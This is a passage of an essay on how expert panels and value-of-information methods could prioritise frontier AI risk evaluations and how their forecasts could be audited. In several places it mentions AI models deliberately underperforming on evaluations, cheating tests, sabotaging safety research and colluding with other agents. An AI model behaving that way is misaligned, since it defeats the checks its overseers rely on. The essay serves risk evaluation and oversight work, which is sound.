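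Averaging helped more than discussion. On an error score where zero is perfect, the median individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the median group 0.032, about a quarter less. The second round lowered the groups' score to 0.027. Part of the groups' advantage is mathematical, because the error of an average guess is never larger than the average error of the individual guesses. If the truth is 10 and two people guess 4 and 14, they miss by an average of 5, but their average guess of 9 misses by only 1.

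The protocol's averaging can also mislead. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an event between 1% and 3%, and another puts it between 40% and 60%. Averaging their limits gives a range of 20.5% to 31.5%, which neither expert believes. Combining their full probability distributions instead would keep both views visible. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run rare disease trials, describes the evidence on averaging limits as mixed and says that combining distributions may work better.

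Other evidence for the protocol comes partly from people who use it. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by some of the protocol's developers, cites accurate group predictions about which research findings would replicate. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to score emerging issues for novelty and impact, reports that it did well against prediction markets in early studies. These results are encouraging for questions whose answers can be checked, but they don't show that the protocol improves scores for novelty or impact.

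### Anchoring, overconfidence and credentials

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure. In the reef test, the median participant changed only three of 13 best estimates after seeing the group's answers, even though the organisers had sent out blank forms for the second round. The pre-filled survey form in the 2025 AI study could make anchoring worse. Keeping an estimate isn't always a sign of bias, since some people had good reasons for their first answer. But Hemming and colleagues found that when individuals changed a best estimate, a median of 67% of their changes brought it closer to the truth, so more revision might have helped.

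Participants were also overconfident, even though the organisers had chosen a question format that had reduced overconfidence in earlier experiments. Their 80% ranges should have contained the truth about ten times in 13, but the median participant's did so nine times. The groups improved from nine to ten in the second round.

Men's ranges contained the truth 61% of the time and women's 81%, partly because women gave wider ranges. The researchers compared participants on many characteristics, so this difference could be a fluke, though earlier research had also found men more overconfident. Participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts.

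Participants' accuracy had no important correlation with their years of experience or their ratings of their own expertise. The 13 participants whom colleagues had recommended as experts did not clearly outperform the six recommended as novices, though these groups are too small for a firm conclusion. Most participants worked in marine science or related fields, so the result doesn't show that people with no relevant background would have done as well. It does suggest that an AI panel shouldn't give extra weight to its most senior members without first testing their judgement.

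### More accurate or only closer together?

Experts' estimates can converge in a second round without becoming more accurate. Suppose five people estimate 10, 12, 15, 20 and 60, and the true figure is 50. If the last person sees the others' answers and drops to 30, the estimates are closer together, but their average falls from 23.4 to 17.4, further from the true figure.

Anonymity doesn't prevent participants from influencing one another. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports a laboratory experiment with Delphi-like rounds in which participants saw only a summary of the group's answers, yet still influenced one another substantially, even on questions of pure logic. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, meaning how likely people were to be confident and wrong. The paper describes the results of earlier experiments on Delphi-like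 methods as mixed.

In the reef test, six of the eight groups became more accurate in the second round and two became less accurate, but only about half of the changes in the groups' estimates were improvements. A few large corrections probably outweighed many small errors. For example, one participant first entered 60 for the starfish question, then rechecked the data and corrected it to 0.6, when the true figure was 0.14.

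Hemming and colleagues had no control group that simply answered twice, so they couldn't separate the effect of discussion from that of thinking again. RAND's early experiment had such a group, which improved as much as the group that received feedback. The best-supported reason for a second round is that it exposes misread questions and gives people another chance to think. Convergence alone is not evidence that a panel is right.

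### Why a bigger panel may not help

Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. If *n* people have the same typical error, and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of their average is √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*) times that of one person.

| Correlation between errors | Average of 7 people | Average of 58 people |
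|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% of one person's error | 13% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 71% |

With a correlation of 0.5, adding another 51 people would hardly help. Similarly, in the reef test, averaging all 58 people gave a first-round error score of 0.030, hardly better than the typical group of five to nine. Adding experts to the AI study would narrow its published intervals but wouldn't remove a mistake that most AI specialists share.

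People with similar training are more likely to make the same mistakes, so *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* calls consulting diverse groups best practice. The theory is sound, but the reef test didn't compare mixed groups with uniform ones, so it can't show how much diversity helps.

### How influenza crowded out other pandemics

Hemming and colleagues also cite research showing that people judge unfamiliar events by what they can easily recall. WHO's experts noticed this in 2017, when the diseases with the most support had all caused recent outbreaks. British pandemic planning shows that relying on a familiar example can do serious damage.

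*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". From 2005, the government's risk assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. Before COVID-19, they included only two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in people. In the 2019 edition, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people and an outbreak of a new disease would kill 200.

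The planners had therefore thought of new diseases but assumed outbreaks would stay small. They based the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. An expert committee had advised that such an event was likely, but said it couldn't estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. The health department nevertheless used SARS as its only model for a new disease.

As a result, neither scenario gave anyone a reason to prepare contact tracing for a pandemic. In the smaller one, basic contact tracing contained the outbreak. In the influenza scenario, the planners treated mass illness as unavoidable and gave little thought to stopping it. The assessments also referred to a national plan for SARS, but the government didn't produce one when the inquiry asked, and Hallett isn't satisfied that it existed.

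Katharine Hammond, who ran the government unit responsible for the assessments, told the inquiry that it didn't realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. Anyone with a limited evaluation budget faces the same problem. Hallett also wrote with hindsight, and a single case can't show how often planning fails this way. But SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do, and a 2010 review of the response to swine flu had warned that people might mistake a worst-case scenario for a prediction.

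Hallett accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk. The planners put the right risk first but were badly prepared because they treated it as representative of all pandemics. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a good test of whether a model helps with known pathogens as a test of every way the model might contribute to an epidemic.

The government added more general pandemic scenarios in 2022. The Business Continuity Institute's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reports that the July 2026 edition of the public risk register ranks a pandemic as one of the two most severe risks to the country.

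### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

| Safeguard | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging several private estimates | Beat the typical individual in the reef test | Tested |
| Asking for limits and a confidence level | Reduced overconfidence in earlier experiments, but didn't remove it | Tested |
| Choosing panellists by seniority or reputation | Didn't predict accuracy in the reef test | Tested, with little support |
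| Holding a second round | Accuracy often improves, but rethinking may be the cause | Partly tested |
| Keeping answers anonymous | RAND's anonymous groups did better than face-to-face ones, but people still influence one another | Partly tested |
| Leaving out the first answers of people who quit | Made the reef groups slightly more accurate | Tested once |
| Having separate people set the weights and score the candidates | Makes it harder to favour a particular candidate, but its effect on accuracy is unknown | Customary |
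| Excluding issues that most panellists know | Keeps the list novel, but its effect on usefulness is unknown | Customary |
| Giving panellists the issues in different orders | Spreads the effects of fatigue, but nobody has shown how large they are | Customary |

A customary safeguard may still be worth having, especially if it takes almost no effort. The organisers of the biodiversity scan could test one of their safeguards with data they already collect, by checking whether the same issue scores worse when it appears late in a panellist's list. Sutherland and colleagues report no such comparison for the 2026 scan.

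## What a repeated scan for frontier AI would need

These safeguards help little if the panel scores the wrong thing. To decide what to evaluate first, a scan needs a rule for choosing tests. Health economists have one based on the value of information, which is the loss that a test result can be expected to avoid. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the value of perfect information, which would remove all uncertainty, from the value of what a particular study would find. A study is worth doing if the value of its findings exceeds its cost.

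Minelli and Baio (2015) report in *Value of Information* that NICE had promoted and used such methods for over a decade, but that bodies that commission research had been much slower to adopt them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends the same rule for AI risk assessment.

### Why the smaller risk can come first

Suppose a developer is worried about two risks. Each would cause a loss of 1,000 if real, and each has a mitigation costing 150 that would prevent the whole loss. Experts think Risk A is 90% likely to be real and Risk B 10%.

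Without a test, the developer should mitigate A, because 150 is much less than the expected loss of 900. It should not mitigate B, because the expected loss is only 100. With a perfect test, it would pay for a mitigation only if the risk was real.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the risk is real | 90% | 10% |
| Expected cost of doing nothing | 900 | 100 |
| Cost of mitigating | 150 | 150 |
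| Best choice without a test | Mitigate, for 150 | Do nothing, for 100 |
| Expected cost with a perfect test | 90% × 150 = 135 | 10% × 150 = 15 |
| Value of the test | 150 − 135 = 15 | 100 − 15 = 85 |

The developer should therefore test B first, although A is much worse. It already knows enough to mitigate A and should do so in the meantime.

Both tests have a 10% chance of changing the decision. If A turns out not to be real, the developer avoids spending 150 unnecessarily. If B turns out to be real, the developer spends 150 to avoid a loss of 1,000, a gain of 850. A panel can therefore work out the value of a test by multiplying the chance that it changes the decision by the average gain when it does.

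### What happens when the test makes mistakes

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes problems that make AI evaluation results hard to compare between models and over time, and adds that developers often report the results in too little detail. Suppose an evaluation has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 73%, about as accurate as England's health horizon scanners were.

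There is a 27% chance that Risk A is real and the test misses it (90% × 30%), and a 7.3% chance that it isn't real and the test correctly clears it (10% × 73%). After a negative result, the risk is still 79% likely to be real (27 ÷ (27 + 7.3)). The developer would mitigate whatever the result, so the test has no value.

For Risk B, the test has a 7% chance of giving a correct alarm and a 24.3% chance of giving a false one. An alarm raises the probability of the risk to 22% (7 out of 31.3) and the expected loss to 224, so the developer should mitigate. A negative result lowers the probability to 4.4%, so the developer should do nothing. The total expected cost is 77, made up of 47 for mitigations (31.3% × 150) and 30 for losses from missed risks (3% × 1,000). The test therefore reduces the original expected cost of 100 by about 23.

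The next table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities.

| Chance that the risk is real | Value of a perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43 | 0 |
| 10% | 85 | 23 |
| 15% | 128 | 55 |
| 30% | 105 | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 75 | 0 |
| 90% | 15 | 0 |

A test is most valuable at 15%, where the developer is undecided because the expected loss equals the cost of mitigating. The imperfect test is useful only between about 6% and 30%, because outside that range neither result would change what the developer does.

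A weak test provides less reassurance when the possible loss is larger. If Risk B could cause a loss of 10,000, the developer should mitigate without waiting. Even a negative result would leave an expected loss of about 440, so it would not justify dropping a mitigation that costs 150.

Some mistakes also affect many tests at once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that if evaluators fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or if the model deliberately underperforms, they will underestimate every risk that depends on those results. A test of whether a model hides its abilities could therefore be more valuable than its place on a list of harms suggests, because it helps evaluators judge how far to trust the other tests.

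### Cost, specialists' time and delay

If each test costs 20, even a perfect test of A isn't worth running, and the imperfect test of B is worth only 3 more than it costs. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies this rule to companies' trials of AI systems. It treats the value of perfect information only as an upper limit, and recommends a trial whose own value is below its cost only if there is a separate stated reason.

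Specialists may be scarcer than money, so a panel should rank tests by value per week of specialists' time. Five two-week tests worth 40 each are a better use of a team's time than one ten-week test worth 85.

Simple tests can also make more demanding ones unnecessary. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with simple tasks, because a model that clearly fails them is unlikely to succeed in realistic conditions. If the model passes, evaluators move on to harder tests that take more resources. One of the paper's examples is HonestCyberEval, which shows a model the code containing a planted security flaw. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to find flaws by itself, but a success is only weak evidence that it could.

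Suppose a perfect test of Risk B costs 40 and yields a net gain of 45. A screening test costs 5, catches 95% of real risks, and raises a false alarm in half the cases where there is no real risk. If evaluators run the perfect test only after an alarm, they use it 54.5% of the time, which reduces its average cost to 22. Missing 5% of real risks lowers the value of the information from 85 to 81, but the net gain after subtracting the cost of both tests rises to 54.

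Urgency also changes the value of a test. If a fifth of the loss from Risk B would come before the result was ready, later mitigation could prevent a loss of only 800. The perfect test's value would fall from 85 to 65, and the imperfect test's from 23 to 9. A slow test can be useless for a risk that arrives quickly, even if it would have been an excellent choice a year earlier.

### Six criteria for the panel

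A panel can't model every candidate in full, but it can estimate the quantities that matter most.

| Criterion | What each panellist estimates |
|---|---|
| Plausible route to harm | The chance that the risk is real, after writing down the steps from the model to the harm |
| Scale | The loss if it is real, and the cost of reducing it |
| Time to arrival | How much of the loss would come before a test result |
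| Chance that a result changes a decision | The probability that a named decision-maker would act differently |
| Feasibility of a test | How often the test would be wrong, and how many weeks of specialists' time it needs |
| Neglect | The chance that nobody else will produce the result in time |

The fourth criterion was missing from MIT's 2025 Delphi study. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends identifying the decision an evaluation will inform before designing the evaluation. Its running example is whether to deploy an AI system that might let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The evaluators then work out which abilities such an attack would need and set the level at which those abilities count as dangerous.

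The organisers would rank the candidates by multiplying the chance that a test changes a decision by the average gain and by the chance that nobody else will run it, then dividing by the number of weeks it needs. The other criteria help panellists estimate the gain, so adding separate points for them would count them twice. The numbers below are invented.

| Candidate test | Chance of changing a decision | Average gain if it does | Chance nobody else does it | Weeks | Priority |
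|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a well-known pathogen | 2% | 900 | 20% | 10 | 0.4 |
| Sabotage of safety research | 15% | 500 | 70% | 12 | 4.4 |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | 20% | 200 | 60% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Quick look at a newly submitted risk | 5% | 600 | 90% | 2 | 13.5 |

The quick look comes first because it takes only two weeks. The pathogen test comes last because the developer already has safeguards and other teams are testing them, even though a wrong decision there would do the most harm.

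Many panellists would rather give scores from 1 to 5 than probabilities, but multiplying these scores would repeat a weakness of the British species scan. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, says there is no theoretically justified way to combine categories defined only in words.

Runge, Rushing and colleagues (2023) offer a compromise in *A simplified method for value of information using constructed scales*. Experts score each uncertainty's size and its relevance to the decision, on scales where twice the score means twice as much. The researchers used the method to set research priorities for managing migratory birds as the climate changes. A panel on AI risks could use it to cut the long list, then estimate probabilities for the short list.

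### Using novelty to widen the search

Organisers should ask panellists which candidate risks they had already heard of. If most of the panel knew nearly all of the long list, the search was too narrow, and organisers should look further before scoring starts. Novelty shouldn't affect a candidate's rank, however, because well-known risks may still be untested.

Careful methods can still favour familiar dangers. The scenarios in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lean towards kinds of cyberattack that have been common in the past. The paper argues that this suits a 12-month forecast because entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm, are probably a small part of the near-term risk. That is reasonable for estimating this year's losses, but a scan also has to find risks early enough to build a test for them.

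### Finding the candidates

Anyone should be able to submit a candidate risk at any time, including nurses, teachers and security staff who see AI in use. A one-page form could have fields for how the harm could happen, any evidence, a decision that might change and a possible test. The organisers shouldn't reject a submission just because the last two fields are blank, since a person who notices a strange failure may not know how to test for it.

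Organisers also need to search for candidates themselves. Incident reports and near misses from developers are the most obvious source. Another is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which lists gaps in the evidence in each section. Language models could help merge duplicates and search the literature. They could also generate candidates, but staff should limit how many of these reach the panel.

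### The panel and its access to models

A panel of about 30 would be large enough if its members have different backgrounds. It should include people who build evaluations, specialists in fields such as biology, security and mental health, and people who have to act on the results.

The European Union's scientific panel is a useful model for keeping scorers independent. The European Commission appoints its 60 members for renewable 24-month terms and publishes their declarations of interests. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one during their term. A scan could apply the same rule to its scorers, while inviting developers' staff to submit candidates and answer questions. Evaluators have interests too, so nobody should score a test that their own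 organisation hopes to run.

All the EU panel's members started together in June 2026. The organisers of a repeated scan would do better to replace a third of the panel each year and have old and new members score the same few unchanged candidates. If the new members gave those candidates higher scores, the organisers would know that part of any rise in other candidates' scores came from the change in membership.

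Some panellists also need to see models before release, and there is a precedent for such access. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities, and launched it publicly on 9 July. A few panellists could sign confidentiality agreements, examine unreleased models and tell the others which scores should change, without passing on dangerous details.

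The EU panel has a weaker form of access. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a third of its members can propose sending a provider a request for information, but the AI Office may refuse. A scan that relied on voluntary access could also be refused, and should publish the names of developers that turned it down.

### Families of risks and effort held in reserve

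Because evaluators can't build a separate test for every candidate risk, they could group related risks into families and develop one adaptable test for each family, much as WHO now uses prototype pathogens. For example, a simulated company network built to test whether an AI agent sabotages safety research could also show whether it steals data or colludes with other agents. But success against one risk wouldn't prove that the others in its family were under control.

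Within a family, the tests should cover different levels of danger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models testing as a search for the highest level of danger a system can reach. Tests often miss things, so evaluators usually underestimate that level. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of noticing that a system has passed a threshold by a distance *d* is 1 − e^(−*kd*), where *k* measures how sensitive the tests are.

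If *k* is 0.5, evaluators have a 39% chance of noticing when the system is one unit past the threshold, 63% at two units and 86% at four. Doubling the sensitivity would raise the chance at one unit to 63%. Tests aimed far above a system's current abilities find nothing yet, while tests aimed only at its current abilities soon become too easy. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend investing in both. Their model puts all danger on a single scale, which is unrealistic for a list that includes both hacking and emotional dependence. Within one family, though, the advice makes sense.

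Evaluators should reserve about a fifth of their time for risks that aren't on the list. The exact share is a judgement, but it should be more than a token amount, because the British species scan missed 44% of the harmful arrivals even by the most favourable count. Evaluators could spend the reserved time on open-ended exploration of new models or on a risk that appears between scans. If this work changed more decisions per week than work on the listed risks, the share should go up.

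### A full scan every six months

Annual scans suit biodiversity better than frontier AI, whose capabilities can change a lot within a year. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test in March 2026, people could solve all of the test's environments and leading AI models scored below 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

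Scores on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, also rose quickly. The best score on its top tier was about 5% at launch in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Neither benchmark measures danger, but a panel could easily dismiss an ability as out of reach in one annual scan and find it widely available by the next.

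*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report needed two updates in late 2025 because AI capabilities were advancing too quickly for its annual cycle. In the foreword to the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio writes that significant changes can happen within months, and sometimes weeks. The United Nations' new scientific panel on AI will still assess risks yearly, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025).

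Six months is a reasonable starting interval between scans. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores took about eight months, so a six-monthly scan would have detected it while it was under way. If each of 30 panellists spent 30 hours on a scan, two scans a year would take 1,800 hours, or roughly one person working full-time for a year. That time is justified if it redirects even one or two long evaluations. Monthly scans would be harder to justify, because panellists would spend most of their time rescoring candidates that hadn't changed.

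The organisers should adjust the interval between scans. If most of the top ten have moved by the next scan, the organisers should scan more often. If hardly any have moved in two scans running, they could wait longer.

### Events that should trigger a new score

Some news can't wait six months. The EU panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models, along with developments in monitoring and in AI that improves itself. A scan should agree beforehand which events call for this kind of review:

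- A model makes a large jump on a test linked to a listed risk.
- A serious incident or near miss occurs, in real use or during an evaluation.
- A safeguard fails, or becomes much cheaper or more expensive.
- Evaluators find that models can recognise or cheat a test the panel relied on.
- A developer releases a model's weights, so that users can remove its safeguards.
- A developer brings forward a release that a test could have affected.

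Any third of the panel should also be able to call for a review. The panel would rescore only the affected candidates, as the CDC does with influenza viruses.

A trigger doesn't always justify more testing. If an incident raised the probability of Risk B from 10% to 30%, the developer should mitigate at once, and the imperfect test would be worth almost nothing. The evaluators could then move on to another risk or build a better test.

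Regular test dates need a safety margin as well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that nobody can run evaluations constantly, so developers set warning levels some months or some amount of computing power short of the dangerous level. If a test takes three months to build and abilities are growing quickly, the trigger for building it has to be at least three months of progress below the point where the developer would need the result.

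### Is a panel too slow?

Expert panels usually take months, but most of that time is spent on preparation and waiting for replies. In a 2017 exercise based on a fictitious outbreak of Lassa fever, teams in Canada, Britain and the Philippines searched and summarised the evidence in five days. They screened 1,104 records and extracted data from 46 studies, passing the work between time zones. *A rapid research needs appraisal methodology to identify evidence gaps* (Sigfrid, Moore and colleagues, 2019) recommends allowing another three to five days to set research priorities.

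The exercise had advantages that a real emergency might not. The organisers had spent four months developing the procedure, trained the reviewers and chosen a disease that scientists had studied since 1969. Even so, they didn't finish checking the data on time. An AI panel could probably rescore one risk within two weeks, but only if its members, forms and access agreements were already in place.

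Two weeks is still too slow if a model is already causing harm. Developers need their own emergency procedures for such cases and shouldn't wait for a panel before stopping a dangerous system.

### Are the values just guesses?

The probabilities are largely guesses, but an order of priority can stay the same even when the guesses are very bad. With perfect tests, B would be worth testing before A if its true probability were anything from about 2% to 90%. The decision to buy the imperfect test is more sensitive to error, because it is right only if the probability is between about 6% and 30%. Organisers should therefore rerun the ranking with each panellist's figures and report which priorities stay the same.

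Getting decision-makers to use the estimates is the harder problem. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, tried this with SWOG, an American network that runs cancer trials. Its executive committee scored nine proposed trials, saw estimates of each trial's value, and scored them again. The estimates ranged from −$2.1 billion to more than $16 billion.

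The committee changed its scores for eight of the nine proposals, and the proposals' ranking changed too. But two scores moved in the opposite direction from the estimates, and no proposal switched between approval and rejection. No comparison group scored the proposals twice without seeing the estimates, so some of the changes may have come from scoring a second time. In the final survey, 42% of respondents supported adding the estimates to the process, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed.

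This modestly supports using such figures as an aid. Producing them should also take little of the evaluation budget, so that most of it goes to the evaluations themselves. *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence* (Claxton, 2024) describes a shortcut that uses information already in a funding application, and the submission form for AI risks could collect similar information.

### Lobbying and dangerous ideas

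A developer might press the panel to drop a risk that threatens its product, and a company that sells tests might press for one its tests already cover. Minelli and Baio warn that the usual way of setting research priorities, by consensus among experts and interested parties, lacks transparency and may give special interests too much influence. Keeping the list secret wouldn't prevent such pressure, but publishing each candidate's scores, the panellists' interests and the reasons for late changes would at least make a suspicious decision visible.

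Misuse is a better reason for secrecy, because a detailed entry on how AI could help someone make a weapon might be useful to that person. The organisers could publish the family, the scores and the planned type of test, but give the steps only to people who need them. They should keep a dated, sealed copy of the full entry so that auditors can check it later. They shouldn't publish test questions, because a developer could train its model to answer them.

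### Would evaluators choose just as well by themselves?

Evaluators might choose just as well without a panel. They know which tests are feasible and often notice odd behaviour first, and nobody has shown that a panel using these six criteria would choose better. Earlier scans also give reason for caution, since simple rules might have matched the experts in Britain and did match WHO's experts.

The Lassa exercise suggests that literature review and expert consultation can complement each other. The team reviewing the literature found 19 research priorities and three outside experts found 21, but only 11 were on both lists. Either method alone would have missed at least eight of the 29 priorities. The exercise doesn't show which priorities were most worth pursuing, and a larger group of experts might have found more.

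The host of an AI scan could run a trial to test whether the panel improves on the evaluators' own choices. Evaluators would write down their ten choices before seeing the panel's, and the host would fund some tests that appeared on only one of the lists. After two years, the host could compare how often each group's tests had changed a decision, per week of work, and score both groups' forecasts. If the evaluators did as well without the panel, the host should keep the open submissions and the public record, but use the panel's time for testing instead.

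## How the scan's forecasts could be audited

A host can score a forecast only if it is specific enough to turn out wrong. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Mouynes (2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks from 15 institutions, including Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund. Only 16% named the event that later moved markets, and three calls explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio. Mouynes calls statements such as "AI is a risk" themes rather than forecasts because they give no odds or deadline. She runs a geopolitical advisory firm and may have reason to be hard on other forecasters, but she used a public rubric and had a second researcher score every outlook independently.

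### From a listed risk to a checkable question

A checkable question names an event, a threshold, a date, a source and a judge. *Will an H5 virus receive an "emergence" risk rating categorized as "high"* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asks whether the CDC's influenza tool will give an H5 virus a "high" emergence rating before 1 January 2026. Twenty-five forecasters together put the chance at 6%. The question lacks only a judge, so an auditor would just need to add who decides disputes.

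If CDC stopped scoring viruses, the answer to the question would still be "no", however dangerous H5 had become. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people in which a similar problem arose. Their median forecast was 40% that OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion in 2025, but nobody could score the question because OpenAI dropped the category in April. A question should therefore name a second source and set out what happens if neither source reports.

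Forecasts can also be misreported after they are collected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented a panel of experts who regularly forecast AI progress. The institute asked panellists to predict how the panel would later vote on which scenario had come closest to reality. It first reported their answers as the probability of each scenario, but a scenario expected to get 30% of the votes does not necessarily have a 30% chance of occurring. The institute corrected the report after readers objected.

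### One vague risk, rewritten

Suppose a panel lists "AI could be used to attack critical infrastructure". Almost any hacking incident would fit this description, as would a false rumour about a power cut. The table shows the entry rewritten as four questions, with invented probabilities.

| Type | Question | Deadline | Source | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early indicator | Does a model take over a simulated water company's network, without human help, in at least 5 of 10 attempts? | End of 2027 | Report from a public institute or outside evaluator | 40% |
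| Early indicator | Do outside testers get a publicly available model to do this despite its safeguards? | June 2028 | Same | 25% |
| Near miss | Does an AI agent that chose most of the steps itself get into a real utility's control system? | End of 2028 | National cybersecurity agency | 15% |
| Final harm | Does such an attack cut off water or electricity to at least 100,000 people for 24 hours? | End of 2030 | Official investigation | 3% |

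Two judges from outside the panel would answer each question separately, and a third would settle disagreements. If nobody else ran the simulated attack, the organisers would have to pay for it. Otherwise, the first indicator could fail only because no one had run the test.

The AI agent's role is the hardest part to judge, because attackers don't publish their methods. The panel should therefore also forecast how many cyberattacks of any kind will cause an outage this large. If such attacks became common, the auditor would know that the danger had grown, even if investigators couldn't establish what AI had done.

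Early indicators are more useful if the panel states beforehand how they would change its forecast. For example, it could put the probability of the final harm at 6% if a model passes the first test by the deadline and 1% if none does. Given a 40% chance of a pass, these figures average out to the 3% in the table. If a model did pass, the auditor could check whether the panel raised its estimate to 6% as stated, years before anyone knew whether the attack would happen.

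### The Brier score

To calculate a Brier score, an auditor codes each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts that number from the stated probability, squares the difference and averages the squares across all forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The British panel of 2013 ranked invasive species without giving probabilities. In the example below, the arrivals are real but the probabilities are invented.

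| Place on the list | Species | Probability | Arrived | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 80% | 9 | 1.00 |
| 11–30 | 20 | 50% | 7 | 5.00 |
| 31–92 | 62 | 25% | 15 | 11.38 |
| Total | 92 | | 31 | 17.38 |

In the top row, each of the nine arrivals differs from the forecast by 0.2, which adds 0.04 when squared, and the one species that did not arrive adds 0.64. Dividing the total of 17.38 by 92 gives a Brier score of about 0.19.

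Giving every species the average rate of 34% would have scored 0.22, so the invented forecasts are about 15% better. That benchmark is demanding because nobody knew the average rate in 2013. Guessing 10% for every species would have scored 0.28.

Exact probabilities for the three groups (90%, 35% and 24%) would have lowered the score only to 0.18. Most of the remaining error comes from grouping species that arrived with species that didn't, so a panel would have to distinguish between species within each group to improve its score. The example doesn't measure the real panel's skill, because its probabilities were invented after the results were known.

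The Brier score also rewards honesty. An expert who believes a risk has a 30% chance of occurring can expect to score 0.21 by answering 30%. Raising the answer to 50% to attract attention, or lowering it to 10% to seem level-headed, would worsen the expected score to 0.25.

With few questions, a single result can change the score a lot. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's own forecasters with a betting market on 16 elections, using a score where lower is better. Alaska was still too close to call. If the Democrat won there, the forecasters would score 0.086 and the market 0.101. If the Republican won, they would score 0.108 and 0.130. The Republican result would worsen each score by more than the 0.015 gap between them under the Democratic result.

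### Why rare harms are hard to score

The 2025 Delphi panel gave 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. If each chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, there would be a 15% chance (0.9^18) that none of them led to catastrophe. Reaching 2030 without one would therefore be mildly surprising, but it wouldn't show that the experts were wrong.

If none of the 18 risks occurred, that would be some evidence against the experts' figures. If the true chance were only 2% each, none would occur 70% of the time, which is almost five times as often as under the experts' figures. Correlation between the risks weakens this test. In the extreme case where all 18 depend on the same scenario, none occurs 90% of the time if that scenario has a 10% chance, and 98% of the time if it has a 2% chance. An auditor in 2030 could then learn almost nothing from the fact that none had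 occurred.

If the forecasts were right, an auditor would need 29 independent risks rated at 10%, or 299 rated at 1%, for the chance of seeing no catastrophe to fall below 5%. No list of AI catastrophes contains that many independent entries.

The Brier score is also a poor way to choose between panels on such questions. If the harm doesn't occur in a given year, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. The panel with the lower forecast therefore looks slightly better each year until the harm occurs, even if it badly underestimated the danger.

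Auditors can check forecasts of whether a test result will change a decision much sooner than forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose evaluators run 20 tests in a year and the panel gave each a 15% chance of changing a decision. About three should do so. If the panel's figures were right and the tests were independent, there would be only a 4% chance that none did. Auditors would therefore learn more about the panel's usefulness from one year of tests than from waiting until 2030 for a catastrophe. The panel and the decision-makers would have to agree beforehand what the decision would be without the test. Otherwise, a manager could claim afterwards that the test had changed it.

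### How forecasts about AI have scored

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 specialists and superforecasters 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 with known outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four questions about it, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance, which is a Brier score of 0.95 on that question.

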